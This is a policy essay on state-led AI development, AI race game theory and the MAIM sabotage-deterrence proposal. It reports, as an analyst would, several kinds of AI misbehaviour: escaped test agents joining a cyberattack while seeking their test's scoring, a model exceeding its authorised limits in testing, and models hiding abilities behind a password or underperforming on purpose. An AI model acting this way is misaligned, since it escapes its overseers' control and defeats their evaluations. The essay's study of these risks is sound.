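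Secret weapons programmes can operate under some outside supervision. Collier (2026) argues in *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* that the reporting rules that grew out of the B-2 stealth bomber programme show how. But this precedent may not fully apply to advanced AI, which, unlike a bomber, might be able to do its overseers' jobs.

### The atomic precedent

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the Manhattan Project, which gave a democracy the atomic bomb before its enemies had one. In February 2025, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

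| | Manhattan Project | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in 2019 money, from the state | Larger sums, mostly from private investors |
| Secrecy | Enforced by the Army, and strict enough to keep most of Congress in the dark | Secret training methods, but public sale of the models |
| Client | The US government | Consumers, companies and many governments |
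| End product | A bomb that would either explode or not | General-purpose systems, with no agreed test for AGI |
| Effect of stopping | Little damage to the economy | Possibly a stock market crash |

The cost comparison with the Manhattan Project has changed the most. The United States government paid for the bomb because nobody else could have. Around 2019, Martin and Halina wrote that only a wealthy state, probably at war, could fund a project on that scale. Companies now raise that much from investors, which removes one of the original reasons for a state project.

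The Army was the only client for the atomic bomb and had no interest in selling it, so it gave up little by keeping the work secret. Gibbons points out that AI companies make money by spreading their models quickly and widely. If the government took over the companies and kept the models to itself, taxpayers would have to replace the revenue that now pays for much of the work.

Tooze (2026) thinks in *Against historic normalization* that this "political economy" most separates AI from the bomb. He repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a crash. A government that wanted to slow AI down would have to worry about pension funds, which adds to the pressure on a state project to keep going.

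The bomb also had a definite end point. Martin and Halina stress that the physics was largely settled before 1942, that the remaining problems were specific ones such as separating enough uranium-235, and that after the Trinity test in July 1945 everyone knew the project had worked. They overstate how sure the government could be of success, because it approved the project mainly on calculations, before anyone had produced a chain reaction. AI developers also have a clearer method now than when Martin and Halina wrote, since adding compute and data has improved models fairly predictably. But nobody knows whether that method leads to superintelligence, or how a project manager would know when to stop.

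The government's role has also changed. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* emphasises that Washington started the atomic project, supervised it and understood the science, whereas companies started the development of advanced AI. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post says the American state has gone from owner to tenant, because the Genesis Mission relies on technology that companies own.

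The nuclear precedent still holds in one respect, because nuclear weapons and advanced AI both need scarce physical inputs (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Governments can count these inputs, guard them and deny them to rivals without building a model themselves.

### What "the state must lead" could mean

People who agree that the state must lead have very different projects in mind. Aschenbrenner expects the leading laboratories to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. He calls this unusually private by the standards of weapons of mass destruction, since no company may possess a complete nuclear weapon. The commission wanted Congress to fund leading AI, cloud and data centre companies through long contracts. Harris and Harris leave open whether the government should nationalise the laboratories or hire them. *The U.S. Army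 and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would have the Army protect and organise the work, as it did in the 1940s.

Only Aschenbrenner's plan and outright nationalisation clearly meet the definition of a state project. The commission's programme would meet it if the contracts gave officials enough control over what the companies built and how they used it.

Amodei's coalition is even further from a government project. Governments would protect the supply chain and keep advanced chips from rivals, but companies such as his own could go on building the models. He has a commercial interest in any plan that leaves the work with companies. But in June 2026, as Gibbons reports, he called for the government to have the power to stop companies from deploying risky models, and in September he urged the whole industry to slow down. Wanting democracies to be ahead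 is consistent with wanting them to go more slowly, provided their lead is large enough.

### How does a state project end?

Barnett and Scher consider what the United States would do if it controlled a superintelligence and China did not have one. China could build its own within months, so the United States would have to stop it, persuade it not to, or accept that the lead will disappear. They think a state that races for superintelligence probably imagines having enough military power to "effectively take over the world", though supporters of such a race seldom put it that way.

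The United States faced a smaller version of this choice after 1945. It had the only atomic bombs, but it had only about nine in mid-1946, and they could not have guaranteed victory over the Soviet Union. That year it offered to give them up once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere, but the Soviet Union refused. Being first gave the United States a monopoly for a few years, followed by a very expensive rivalry. Tooze, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, cites a Brookings estimate that the country spent about $5.5 trillion on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars, of which the Manhattan Project's $2 billion was a tiny part.

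Aschenbrenner hopes for a better outcome, in which democracies pool their work on superintelligence, as Britain and the United States did on the atomic bomb under the Quebec Agreement of 1943. They would offer all other countries a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to attack them. In exchange, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects, and the United States would enforce the arrangement if necessary.

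The weak point in this case is the promise to share benefits. Barnett and Scher think it is probably not technically feasible to make such a promise binding, and they ask what other countries could do if the only state with superintelligence broke it. China would have to decide whether to trust the promise before the United States had superintelligence, because afterwards China's opinion would matter much less.

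Harris and Harris give the project a more specific purpose, which is to develop AI-powered "denial capabilities" that would let the United States stabilise the international situation. The published version redacts what these capabilities are and part of what they would do. There may be good reasons for the redactions, but they leave the public unable to judge the most important part of the plan. The word "denial" could cover anything from blocking cyberattacks to disabling another country's data centres.

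Barnett and Scher also suggest aiming at one specific strategic capability instead of building superintelligence and deciding later what to do with it. A narrower goal might let the project use less capable AI systems, which would be less likely to escape control. Officials would still have to work out whether the capability was enough, whether other countries could retaliate, and how much they would have to interfere abroad to keep the result stable. Keeping it stable might require permanent surveillance of the world's computing, which voters might reject even if the technology worked.

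Barnett and Scher rate a national project as having a high risk of loss of control, war, and locking in a bad regime. They rate only the risk of misuse by criminals and terrorists as low, because fewer people would have access to the models. They think leaving development mostly to companies would carry a higher risk of misuse, a somewhat lower risk of war and lock-in, and the same high risk of loss of control. These ratings are judgements, and they come from an institute that wants a worldwide halt. But someone who shares their fear of losing control would gain little from moving the work from companies to the government.

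### Keeping a lead to have time

In the version of the argument that best withstands these objections, the government helps protect and maintain an American lead to give developers time to stop when something looks dangerous, not to achieve domination. Aschenbrenner describes this as being able to "spend some of our lead" on safety. Competing companies would struggle to do this because one that pauses alone may lose its place to a less careful one. A single project could pause without consulting its competitors, and a government with authority over several companies could make them all pause at once.

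Barnett and Scher would rather build the means to halt AI directly, but even they see some value in a government project. A government that had already brought the country's frontier development together would have fewer developers to coordinate when it wanted to stop, and it could then move the project's staff to building the technology needed to enforce a halt. People who fear superintelligence therefore have a reason not to dismiss a state project entirely.

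The plan still requires a measurable lead. American officials would have to know how good China's best unreleased model was, and test results can be misleading. Barnett and Scher note that a developer might train a model to hide an ability until someone enters a password, and that a model might underperform on purpose. Officials might pause without a lead if they underestimated China, or never pause if they overestimated it.

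The lead also has to be long enough for safety work. Aschenbrenner imagines officials who see ambiguous warning signs and wonder whether to delay the next training run by three months. Two such delays would cut the present lead of about seven months to one. Barnett and Scher think the safety problems may take years or decades to solve. If so, no realistic lead would be enough, and a project that moved quickly would probably solve only the easiest of them.

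Theft could wipe out the lead just when the project needed it. In Aschenbrenner's example, officials are still discussing the three-month delay when they learn that China has stolen the weights and is pressing ahead. He does not say what they should do. Good security would make this less likely, so this version of the argument depends more on the security premise than on the claim about decisive advantage.

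Finally, the people in charge would have to be willing to stop. They would probably have spent years telling Congress that coming second would be a disaster, and they would now have to explain why the project was standing still while China caught up.

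## When does racing make a state less safe?

Whether a state should stop when its own project looks dangerous depends largely on what its rival would do next. Game theorists study this kind of choice by giving each side a number, called a payoff, for every possible outcome. Payoffs have no unit, and only their relative sizes matter in the examples here.

### Two payoff tables

Suppose two states must each decide whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. These are the payoffs for one of them, and the game looks the same from the other side:

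| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If the rival holds back, the state gets 4 from holding back and 3 from racing. If the rival races, the state gets 0 from holding back and 2 from racing. The state has to guess what the rival will do, so let p be its estimate of the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better when 4p is greater than 2 + p, or when p is above 2/3. This game is a trust dilemma because each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it sees more than a 1/3 chance that the other will.

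Now raise the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 5:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 2 |

Racing is now worth 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from holding back, whatever the probability p. The state should race even if it is certain that the rival will hold back. The rival reasons in the same way, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 2, though each would get 4 if both held back.

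People who agree about nearly everything else can reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about the value of being the only state that races. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how two governments might verify a pause, uses the prisoner's dilemma and sets out what the payoffs consist of. In the model, a state values its survival and places extra value on controlling the technology. Each outcome carries some probability of catastrophe, which is higher if anyone races, and a catastrophe wipes out both values. Racing also costs money.

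A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the danger determines which game the states are playing. Survival is worth 80 and full control another 20. The states split control equally unless only one races, in which case that state gets all of it. There is no risk if neither races, and the cost of racing is small enough to ignore.

| | 5% risk of catastrophe if anyone races | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
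| Both hold back | 90 | 90 |
| Race alone | 95 | 80 |
| Both race | 85.5 | 72 |
| Hold back alone | 76 | 64 |

At a 5% risk, racing alone is better for a state than mutual restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 10%, mutual restraint is better and the game becomes a trust dilemma. At 20%, for example, the state should hold back if it sees more than a 44% chance that its rival will too. The 10% threshold rises for a state that cares more about control. If survival is worth 40 and control 60, racing alone is better until the risk reaches 30%. Two officials who agree about the risk can therefore disagree about which game they are in if one of them values control more.

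In the table, a second racer adds no danger. Suppose instead that the risk is 20% with one racer and 30% with two. If the rival races, racing is then worth 63 and holding back is worth 64. The state should then hold back whatever the rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a related model in which losing control can harm a state more than winning would benefit it, and self-interest could then lead countries to a moratorium.

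### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman think the race is really a trust dilemma. They start from the beliefs that lead people to favor a race and ask what else those beliefs imply. They do not try to show that superintelligence is coming or would be hard to control.

Supporters of a race have to believe that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage, since otherwise coming second would be tolerable. They must also believe that states are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean, and care most about their own survival. A rival that did not understand the stakes would not be racing, so there would be no need to beat it.

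Katzke and Futerman argue that these beliefs imply three dangers. A rival that understood the stakes would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the project. The developers might lose control of the system. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign states.

The argument about loss of control is that a state seeking a decisive advantage from AI may build a system it cannot control. A system that can defeat a superpower's armed forces can also defeat those of the state that built it, so anyone who believes AI could give a decisive advantage has to accept that losing control of it would be a disaster. The advantage is decisive only if AI improves too fast for rivals to catch up. At that speed, methods that controlled last month's system might fail on a far more capable one,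 and researchers would have very little time to invent new ones. A race would make loss of control more likely still by moving people and compute from control research to capabilities.

A state gains from racing only if it avoids all three dangers. With a 90% chance of avoiding each, it would avoid all three about 73% of the time. These risks lower the value of racing alone, and if that value falls below the value of mutual restraint, the game is a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone, provided their table lists the second player's payoff first. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same.

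The difference between one in nine and two in three comes entirely from the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman are right that less trust is needed as mutual restraint becomes more attractive compared with a race. But they chose the value of 10 to illustrate the idea, and a government would have to be convinced that mutual restraint was really that much better than a race.

### What if leaders think the danger is small?

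The argument is convincing about how bad loss of control would be. On likelihood, it shows only that a fast jump in capability makes control harder than a slow one would. An official might put the risk at 0.1% if development is slow, accept that a race would make loss of control ten times as likely, and still see a risk of just 1%. Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on how likely loss of control is, yet they conclude that a race would make it highly probable, which their argument does not establish.

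One of their examples shows how much depends on the estimate. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese domination. The example treats these two outcomes as equally bad for the United States. Building therefore carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20% risk, so a government that cared only about its own survival would build, knowing that it was taking a 10% risk with everyone's lives.

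When his colleagues worried that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman ask less of governments. In their example, the United States would hold back purely out of self-interest if it thought the chance of a Chinese project was below 10%.

By the same calculation, leaders who are more confident that they can control advanced AI need to be surer of their rival's restraint before they hold back themselves. If American officials put the risk of losing control at 1%, they would need to be more than 99% sure that China was holding back. No government is likely to be that sure of a rival, so a trust dilemma between such confident leaders would usually end in a race.

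Some leaders also want more than survival. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A leader who believes this may value winning for its own sake, which makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely. *The Manhattan Trap* is a good reply to people who say they want to race only for protection, but it applies less to those who want dominance.

Leaders can also be wrong about the risk, and one government's mistake is enough to make both states race. Suppose the first table is true, but the leaders of one state believe the second. They will race whatever the other state does. The other state understands the game, but it can see that its rival will race, so its best reply is to race too. Both end up with 2 instead of 4. To avoid this, American officials would have to understand the danger and believe that Chinese officials understood it too, and the Chinese would have to believe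 the same of them.

### Trading safety for speed

In the tables, each state has only two choices, but a project can also decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) made this the central choice in its model, which many later papers build on.

Each team in the model has a certain capability and picks a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, because precautions take time and money. The team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

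A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, meaning how much each team dislikes the other's success. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, both know everyone's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can still win by choosing a level just below s − D. Its expected payoff would be about s − D, since that is its chance of avoiding disaster. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect s(1 − e). The follower therefore has no reason to cut corners and overtake as long as

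s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the probability of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5 and the lead stays the same, the leader raises safety to 0.6, and the probability of disaster falls to 40%. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader chooses complete safety.

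In this model, the follower never builds anything. The leader, the more capable team, causes the disaster because it fears that the follower might cut corners to overtake it. Halving the enmity between the teams improves safety exactly as much as doubling the lead, as long as safety is still below its maximum of 1. American policy has mostly tried to increase the lead, through export controls and faster development. If those measures also make the two countries more hostile, the added hostility can cancel out the safety gained from a larger lead.

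Adding teams increases the danger when capabilities are public. In an invented example where each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2 and enmity is 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 42% chance of disaster with two teams and 67% with five. A state project could reduce the number of teams by merging several American companies, but this could reduce the risk very little if it turned a commercial race into a national one, because two governments may dislike each other's success more than companies do. Five teams with enmity of 0.5 have a 45% chance of disaster, only about three percentage points more than two bitterly hostile states with enmity of 1.

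All these results assume that a big enough lead can buy complete safety, which Barnett and Scher doubt.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

The most surprising result in *Racing to the Precipice* concerns information. The model has three versions. In one, teams know nothing about anybody's capability, including their own. In another, each team knows only its own, and in the last, everyone knows everything. These are the chances of disaster that the paper's formulas give for two teams:

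| Enmity | Highest possible capability | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A race is at least as safe when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, as when they know more. A team that does not know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners will help it, so it has less reason to try. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks, but a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races, even between two strong teams. If capabilities vary widely, close races are more common than races between two weak teams, so public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. When enmity is low, private knowledge can be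 the more dangerous of the two, as in the last row.

This finding would count against the view that openness makes states safer, but it assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced that assumption with a chance of winning that rises with the score. How steeply it rises depends on a parameter called decisiveness. A lead of 0.3 in the final score gives a 57% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and 86% when it is 6. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader's chance approaches 100% and the model gives the earlier D/e result again.

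When luck matters a lot, cutting corners on safety gains a state little, and neither side takes the risk. As luck matters less and the race becomes more decisive, the danger rises in almost every case. At lower decisiveness, secrecy is more dangerous than public knowledge, because states that are far apart do not know it and compete anyway. Public knowledge becomes more dangerous only at high decisiveness, above about 6 in the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information therefore holds for races in which a small lead almost guarantees victory, but not for most others.

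The revised model also lets the loser cause a disaster, for instance by testing a dangerous system of its own. This makes the race more dangerous overall. The weaker state takes more care, because its choices now matter even if it loses. But each state also gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, just as a country that cuts its carbon emissions gets only part of the benefit, and this effect is stronger.

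Emery-Xu and colleagues use four historical cases to illustrate how information affects races. In the missile gap, Soviet secrecy and boasting drove an American build-up. Sputnik was public proof that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space. The American programme had been drifting but launched a satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret without setting off a race. Most countries without nuclear weapons have stayed out of the competition because they know how far behind they are.

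These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. The paper classes South Africa as close to a capable leader, though it was far behind the nuclear powers. And no one can know whether the United States would have built fewer missiles if the Soviet Union had shown it a real lead.

Their atomic example is more useful for thinking about AI. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much closer a given investment would bring a country to a bomb. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take, and spending rose steeply. Decisiveness can therefore increase during a race, and the pressure to cut corners increases with it.

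Something similar may be happening in AI. Adding compute and data now brings fairly predictable gains, making competition between companies more decisive than when Armstrong and colleagues wrote. If the route from there to superintelligence also becomes clear, publishing exactly how close two rivals are could become more dangerous just when governments most want to know. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn in their plain-language summary, *Information in risky technology races*, against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

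### The rival's chance to respond

The payoff tables assume that both states choose once, at the same time. A real race would last longer, and each side could watch the other and change course. This matters even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the payoffs in the second table arrive every year for ten years. A state that races gets 5 a year until the rival joins in, and 2 a year after that. If both hold back, it gets 4 a year. Racing yields a higher total only if the rival takes more than six years and eight months to respond, and Chinese developers have recently been about seven months behind American ones. A state that starts a race against a rival that was holding back therefore mostly creates a competitor for itself, unless it can gain a decisive advantage before the rival reacts.

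Rendall and colleagues also point out that at most one state can win a race, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. An American official who compares an American victory with a Chinese one overlooks the possibility that the race itself could lead to the Chinese victory.

The game can also change as the technology becomes more dangerous. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. While the risk is low compared with the profits from going further, each company prefers to continue whatever the other does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop if the other stops. For example, if another month of work would raise future profits by 3% and carry a 2% chance of disaster, a company does better to continue even if its rival has stopped. If the chance of disaster is 4%, the company does better to stop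 once its rival has. The same two companies can therefore begin in something like a prisoner's dilemma and end up in a trust dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think the model may also apply to states.

Some company leaders say they are already at the later stage. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These statements don't commit the speakers to anything, and they concern companies rather than governments, but they do describe the preferences of a trust dilemma.

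In *Racing to Ruin*, the outcome then depends on trust, because each company may suspect that its rival is the kind that will never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, both keep going until there is a disaster, even when neither is actually that kind of company. With moderate trust, they might stop at once or keep racing until disaster. Better monitoring can make things worse at first, because a company that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped is tempted to let the rival stop first. Stopping becomes the safe choice again only when detection is fast enough.

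Fudenberg and Koh's later model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), is closer to how AI developers work. Two companies can slow down, pause and start again while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the most advanced AI is ahead of that research. The companies race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. At levels in between, either behavior can last. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain but doesn't guarantee it. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company that starts racing in secret can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. A secret state project would cause the same problem between countries.

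This result and the finding that information is dangerous do not conflict, because they concern different kinds of information. A state can be tempted to cut corners when it learns that a rival is close behind, but learning that the rival has stopped can let it stop as well.

A lead does not always help either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states that might use a technology before they know how to make it safe, finds that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard waits unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work by Eoghan Stafford and others in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support, since falling behind led players of a simplified game to develop less safely. The result is only weak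 evidence of how a government would behave with its survival at stake. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a big American lead would make the race safer, because the lead also puts China further behind.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much joint restraint could reduce the risk of catastrophe when companies race. It models the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they share a limit on how much compute they put into making AI more capable, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 6%.

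Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not findings. He also assumed that a year's pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, so delay was bound to look valuable. His comparison between policies is more informative than the percentages. If every laboratory had to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, up from 5%, but kept racing, the risk would fall only to about 54%. One laboratory slowing down alone would also achieve much less than a limit on all of them. If the same holds between states, a careful American project would be safer than a careless one, but most of the danger would remain while the race continued.

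### What the incidents of 2026 add

All these models need a figure for how likely developers are to lose control, and two events in 2026 provide some evidence about it.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 escaped OpenAI test agents had joined in the July attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how their test was scored. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on July 20 that its agents had probably carried out the attack. That was a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

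OpenAI could still contain the agents once it knew, so this was not a full loss of control. But it shows that systems well short of superintelligence can work together against their developer's intentions, and that the developer may be slow to notice. Such a delay would matter far more with a system that could do serious damage within a week.

In September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The problem had evidently persisted since July. But OpenAI caught it before release and gave up a launch in a fiercely competitive market. So companies don't always put competition ahead of caution, at least when they are competing for customers. Officials who thought they were competing for their country's survival might find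 it harder to wait.

Both events give some reason to think that a 1% estimate of the risk is too low, but they involved much weaker systems than a state project would aim to build, and no one can derive a probability for superintelligence from them. Katzke and Futerman calculate that a government needs to be 99% sure that China is holding back if it puts its own risk at 1%, but only 80% sure if it puts that risk at 20%.

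## Would a rival sabotage or attack a project close to success?

A state that is falling behind could try to stop the leader by force or stealth, an option that the race models mostly leave out. No state is publicly known to have done this to a frontier AI project. The case for expecting it rests on theory, older weapons programmes and a few policy exercises.

### Why a state might fight early

Suppose a state is about as strong as its rival now but expects to be far weaker in three years. If it thinks a fight is coming anyway, it does better to fight now. Scholars call this a preventive war. In a pre-emptive war, a state strikes because it believes an enemy attack is about to begin. Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND writes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a pre-emptive war may be legal but a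 preventive one usually is not.

The stronger state could promise to behave well later, but nobody could enforce that promise or a promise to share the benefits. The weaker state therefore has to judge its rival by what the rival will be able to do. This is a security dilemma, because even if the United States built superintelligence purely for protection, China would have much the same reason for alarm as if the aim were conquest.

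*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two proposals for preventive attacks on a rival's nuclear programme. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's programme. Neither attack happened, even though neither country had a bomb yet. Israel did destroy an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq was a much weaker opponent. These few cases suggest that governments are very reluctant to attack a major power's programme, and the United States and China can now both retaliate with nuclear weapons.

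Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that a rival would sabotage or attack a project. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and politicians may dismiss it as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over a rival's seemingly harmless computer research, but the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. They add that a race would worsen tensions over Taiwan and its chip factories, so a war could also start there.

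China's leaders might not want to stop an American project. Mueller suggests that they could let the Americans get to AGI first, steal the results and try to put them to better use, in which case an attack would destroy what they hoped to copy. He adds that they might doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI owned by a private laboratory. A state project would remove that doubt, so moving the work from companies to the government could make an attack more likely even if the technology stayed the same.

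### Mutual assured AI malfunction

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the threat of sabotage already restrains any state that wants to dominate others through AI. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). They think a rival would act because it feared both being dominated by the state that built the AI and that state losing control of it.

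Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly drastic steps:

1. Spies read a developer's internal messages, break into its employees' phones and learn what it is building.
2. Hackers, or insiders whom a foreign state has planted or blackmailed, secretly corrupt the training data or the model weights, or make chips fail more often. The finished model is then disappointing.
3. The rival openly attacks the data centre's cooling system or power supply over the internet, or deletes code.
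4. It bombs data centres or the power plants that supply them.
5. It threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI, or attacks many data centres at once.

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default because they think the lower steps are easy and the upper ones are hard to defend against. They say a spy could get into most companies using a single undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or Slack. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a developer might mistake sabotage for bad luck. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground might take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still reach it.

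This probably does not describe the world today. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that companies are already running several "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence. If rivals were ready to wreck any such project, the companies would probably have held back or been attacked. Perhaps foreign governments don't believe that superintelligence is close, or perhaps they have sabotaged training runs without anyone noticing. It is unclear from the public record which explanation is right. Data centres are vulnerable to attack. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though neither of those countries has nuclear weapons.

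For MAIM to prevent a race, a rival has to see a dangerous project in time, and both sides have to know what would provoke an attack. The damage from an attack must last long enough to matter, and the victim must not respond with a wider war. To meet these conditions, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states make their escalation ladders clear to one another, develop better cyberweapons so that they need not use missiles, and build data centres far from cities. States would also open data centres to some inspection, keep AI chips away from reckless regimes and agree not to fortify their projects.

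### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What it should prevent | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through AI |
| What triggers a response | An attack | A judgement that a project has become too dangerous |
| When the response comes | After the attack begins | Before the project succeeds |
| What the offender loses | Its cities | Its project, perhaps only for a time |
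| What keeps the peace | Weapons that can survive a first strike | Data centres that cannot survive one |
| What a false alarm could cause | Nuclear war | A ruined project and possibly a war |

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM reverses the incentives of Cold War deterrence. Neither superpower gained anything by striking early, because each knew that enough enemy weapons would survive to destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state has to strike first and may lose everything if it waits too long.

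Hendrycks and colleagues compare their proposed ban on fortified data centres to the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, under which the superpowers deliberately stayed vulnerable. The comparison works only in part. The treaty discouraged both sides from attacking because each remained open to retaliation, but leaving data centres exposed could encourage a first strike.

A threat to ruin a training run is easier to believe than a threat to kill millions of people. But a state that stands to lose only its data centres may decide that superintelligence is worth the risk.

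### Would the threat work?

Mazarr objects, as he and two RAND colleagues first did in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), that intelligence about a rival's AI would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that satellite photographs would not help much. Hendrycks and colleagues expect spies to provide some of the missing information. They also think states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules. Inspections might help, but a state would have to agree to them before its rival's suspicions became dangerous.

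Mazarr also sees no obvious point at which to attack. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a possible threshold, which is AI research that runs entirely without people. But AI already does much of the engineering, and the human share could shrink gradually, without any clear day on which research became autonomous. If Mazarr is right about the pace, rivals also have less to fear, because no single step would bring dominance. His objection is weaker if progress is sudden, which is what supporters of MAIM worry about.

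Making the damage last is another problem. A developer can keep copies of its code and model weights in many places, so deleting them at one site may achieve little. Destroying chips does more, because a copy of a model is useless without hardware to run it. But a large company can move work to another data centre, and Mazarr and his colleagues doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that missile strikes are probably unnecessary, since cyberattacks could do the job. They compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges. Iran, however, replaced the damaged centrifuges and continued enriching uranium.

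Covert sabotage is also a poor warning, because a developer that blames faulty chips for its failed training run won't learn that continuing is dangerous. A state could announce that it is able to sabotage projects without admitting to any particular attack, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, but its rival might think it is bluffing.

MAIM depends on how the victim responds, and this may be the hardest condition to secure. Mueller writes that a state trying to deter attacks on its AI industry would probably have to threaten more than retaliation in kind. If the United States made such a threat and China believed it, China would leave American data centres alone and MAIM would fail. If China attacked anyway, the United States would have to back down or escalate. Covert attacks carry less of this risk, because the victim may not be able to prove who was responsible.

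MAIM could even speed up the race. Mazarr points out that a state that reaches superintelligence before it is attacked may be able to block the attack, so the threat gives it a reason to hurry. Its rival would be watching for any sign of a final sprint, and Mazarr and his colleagues fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

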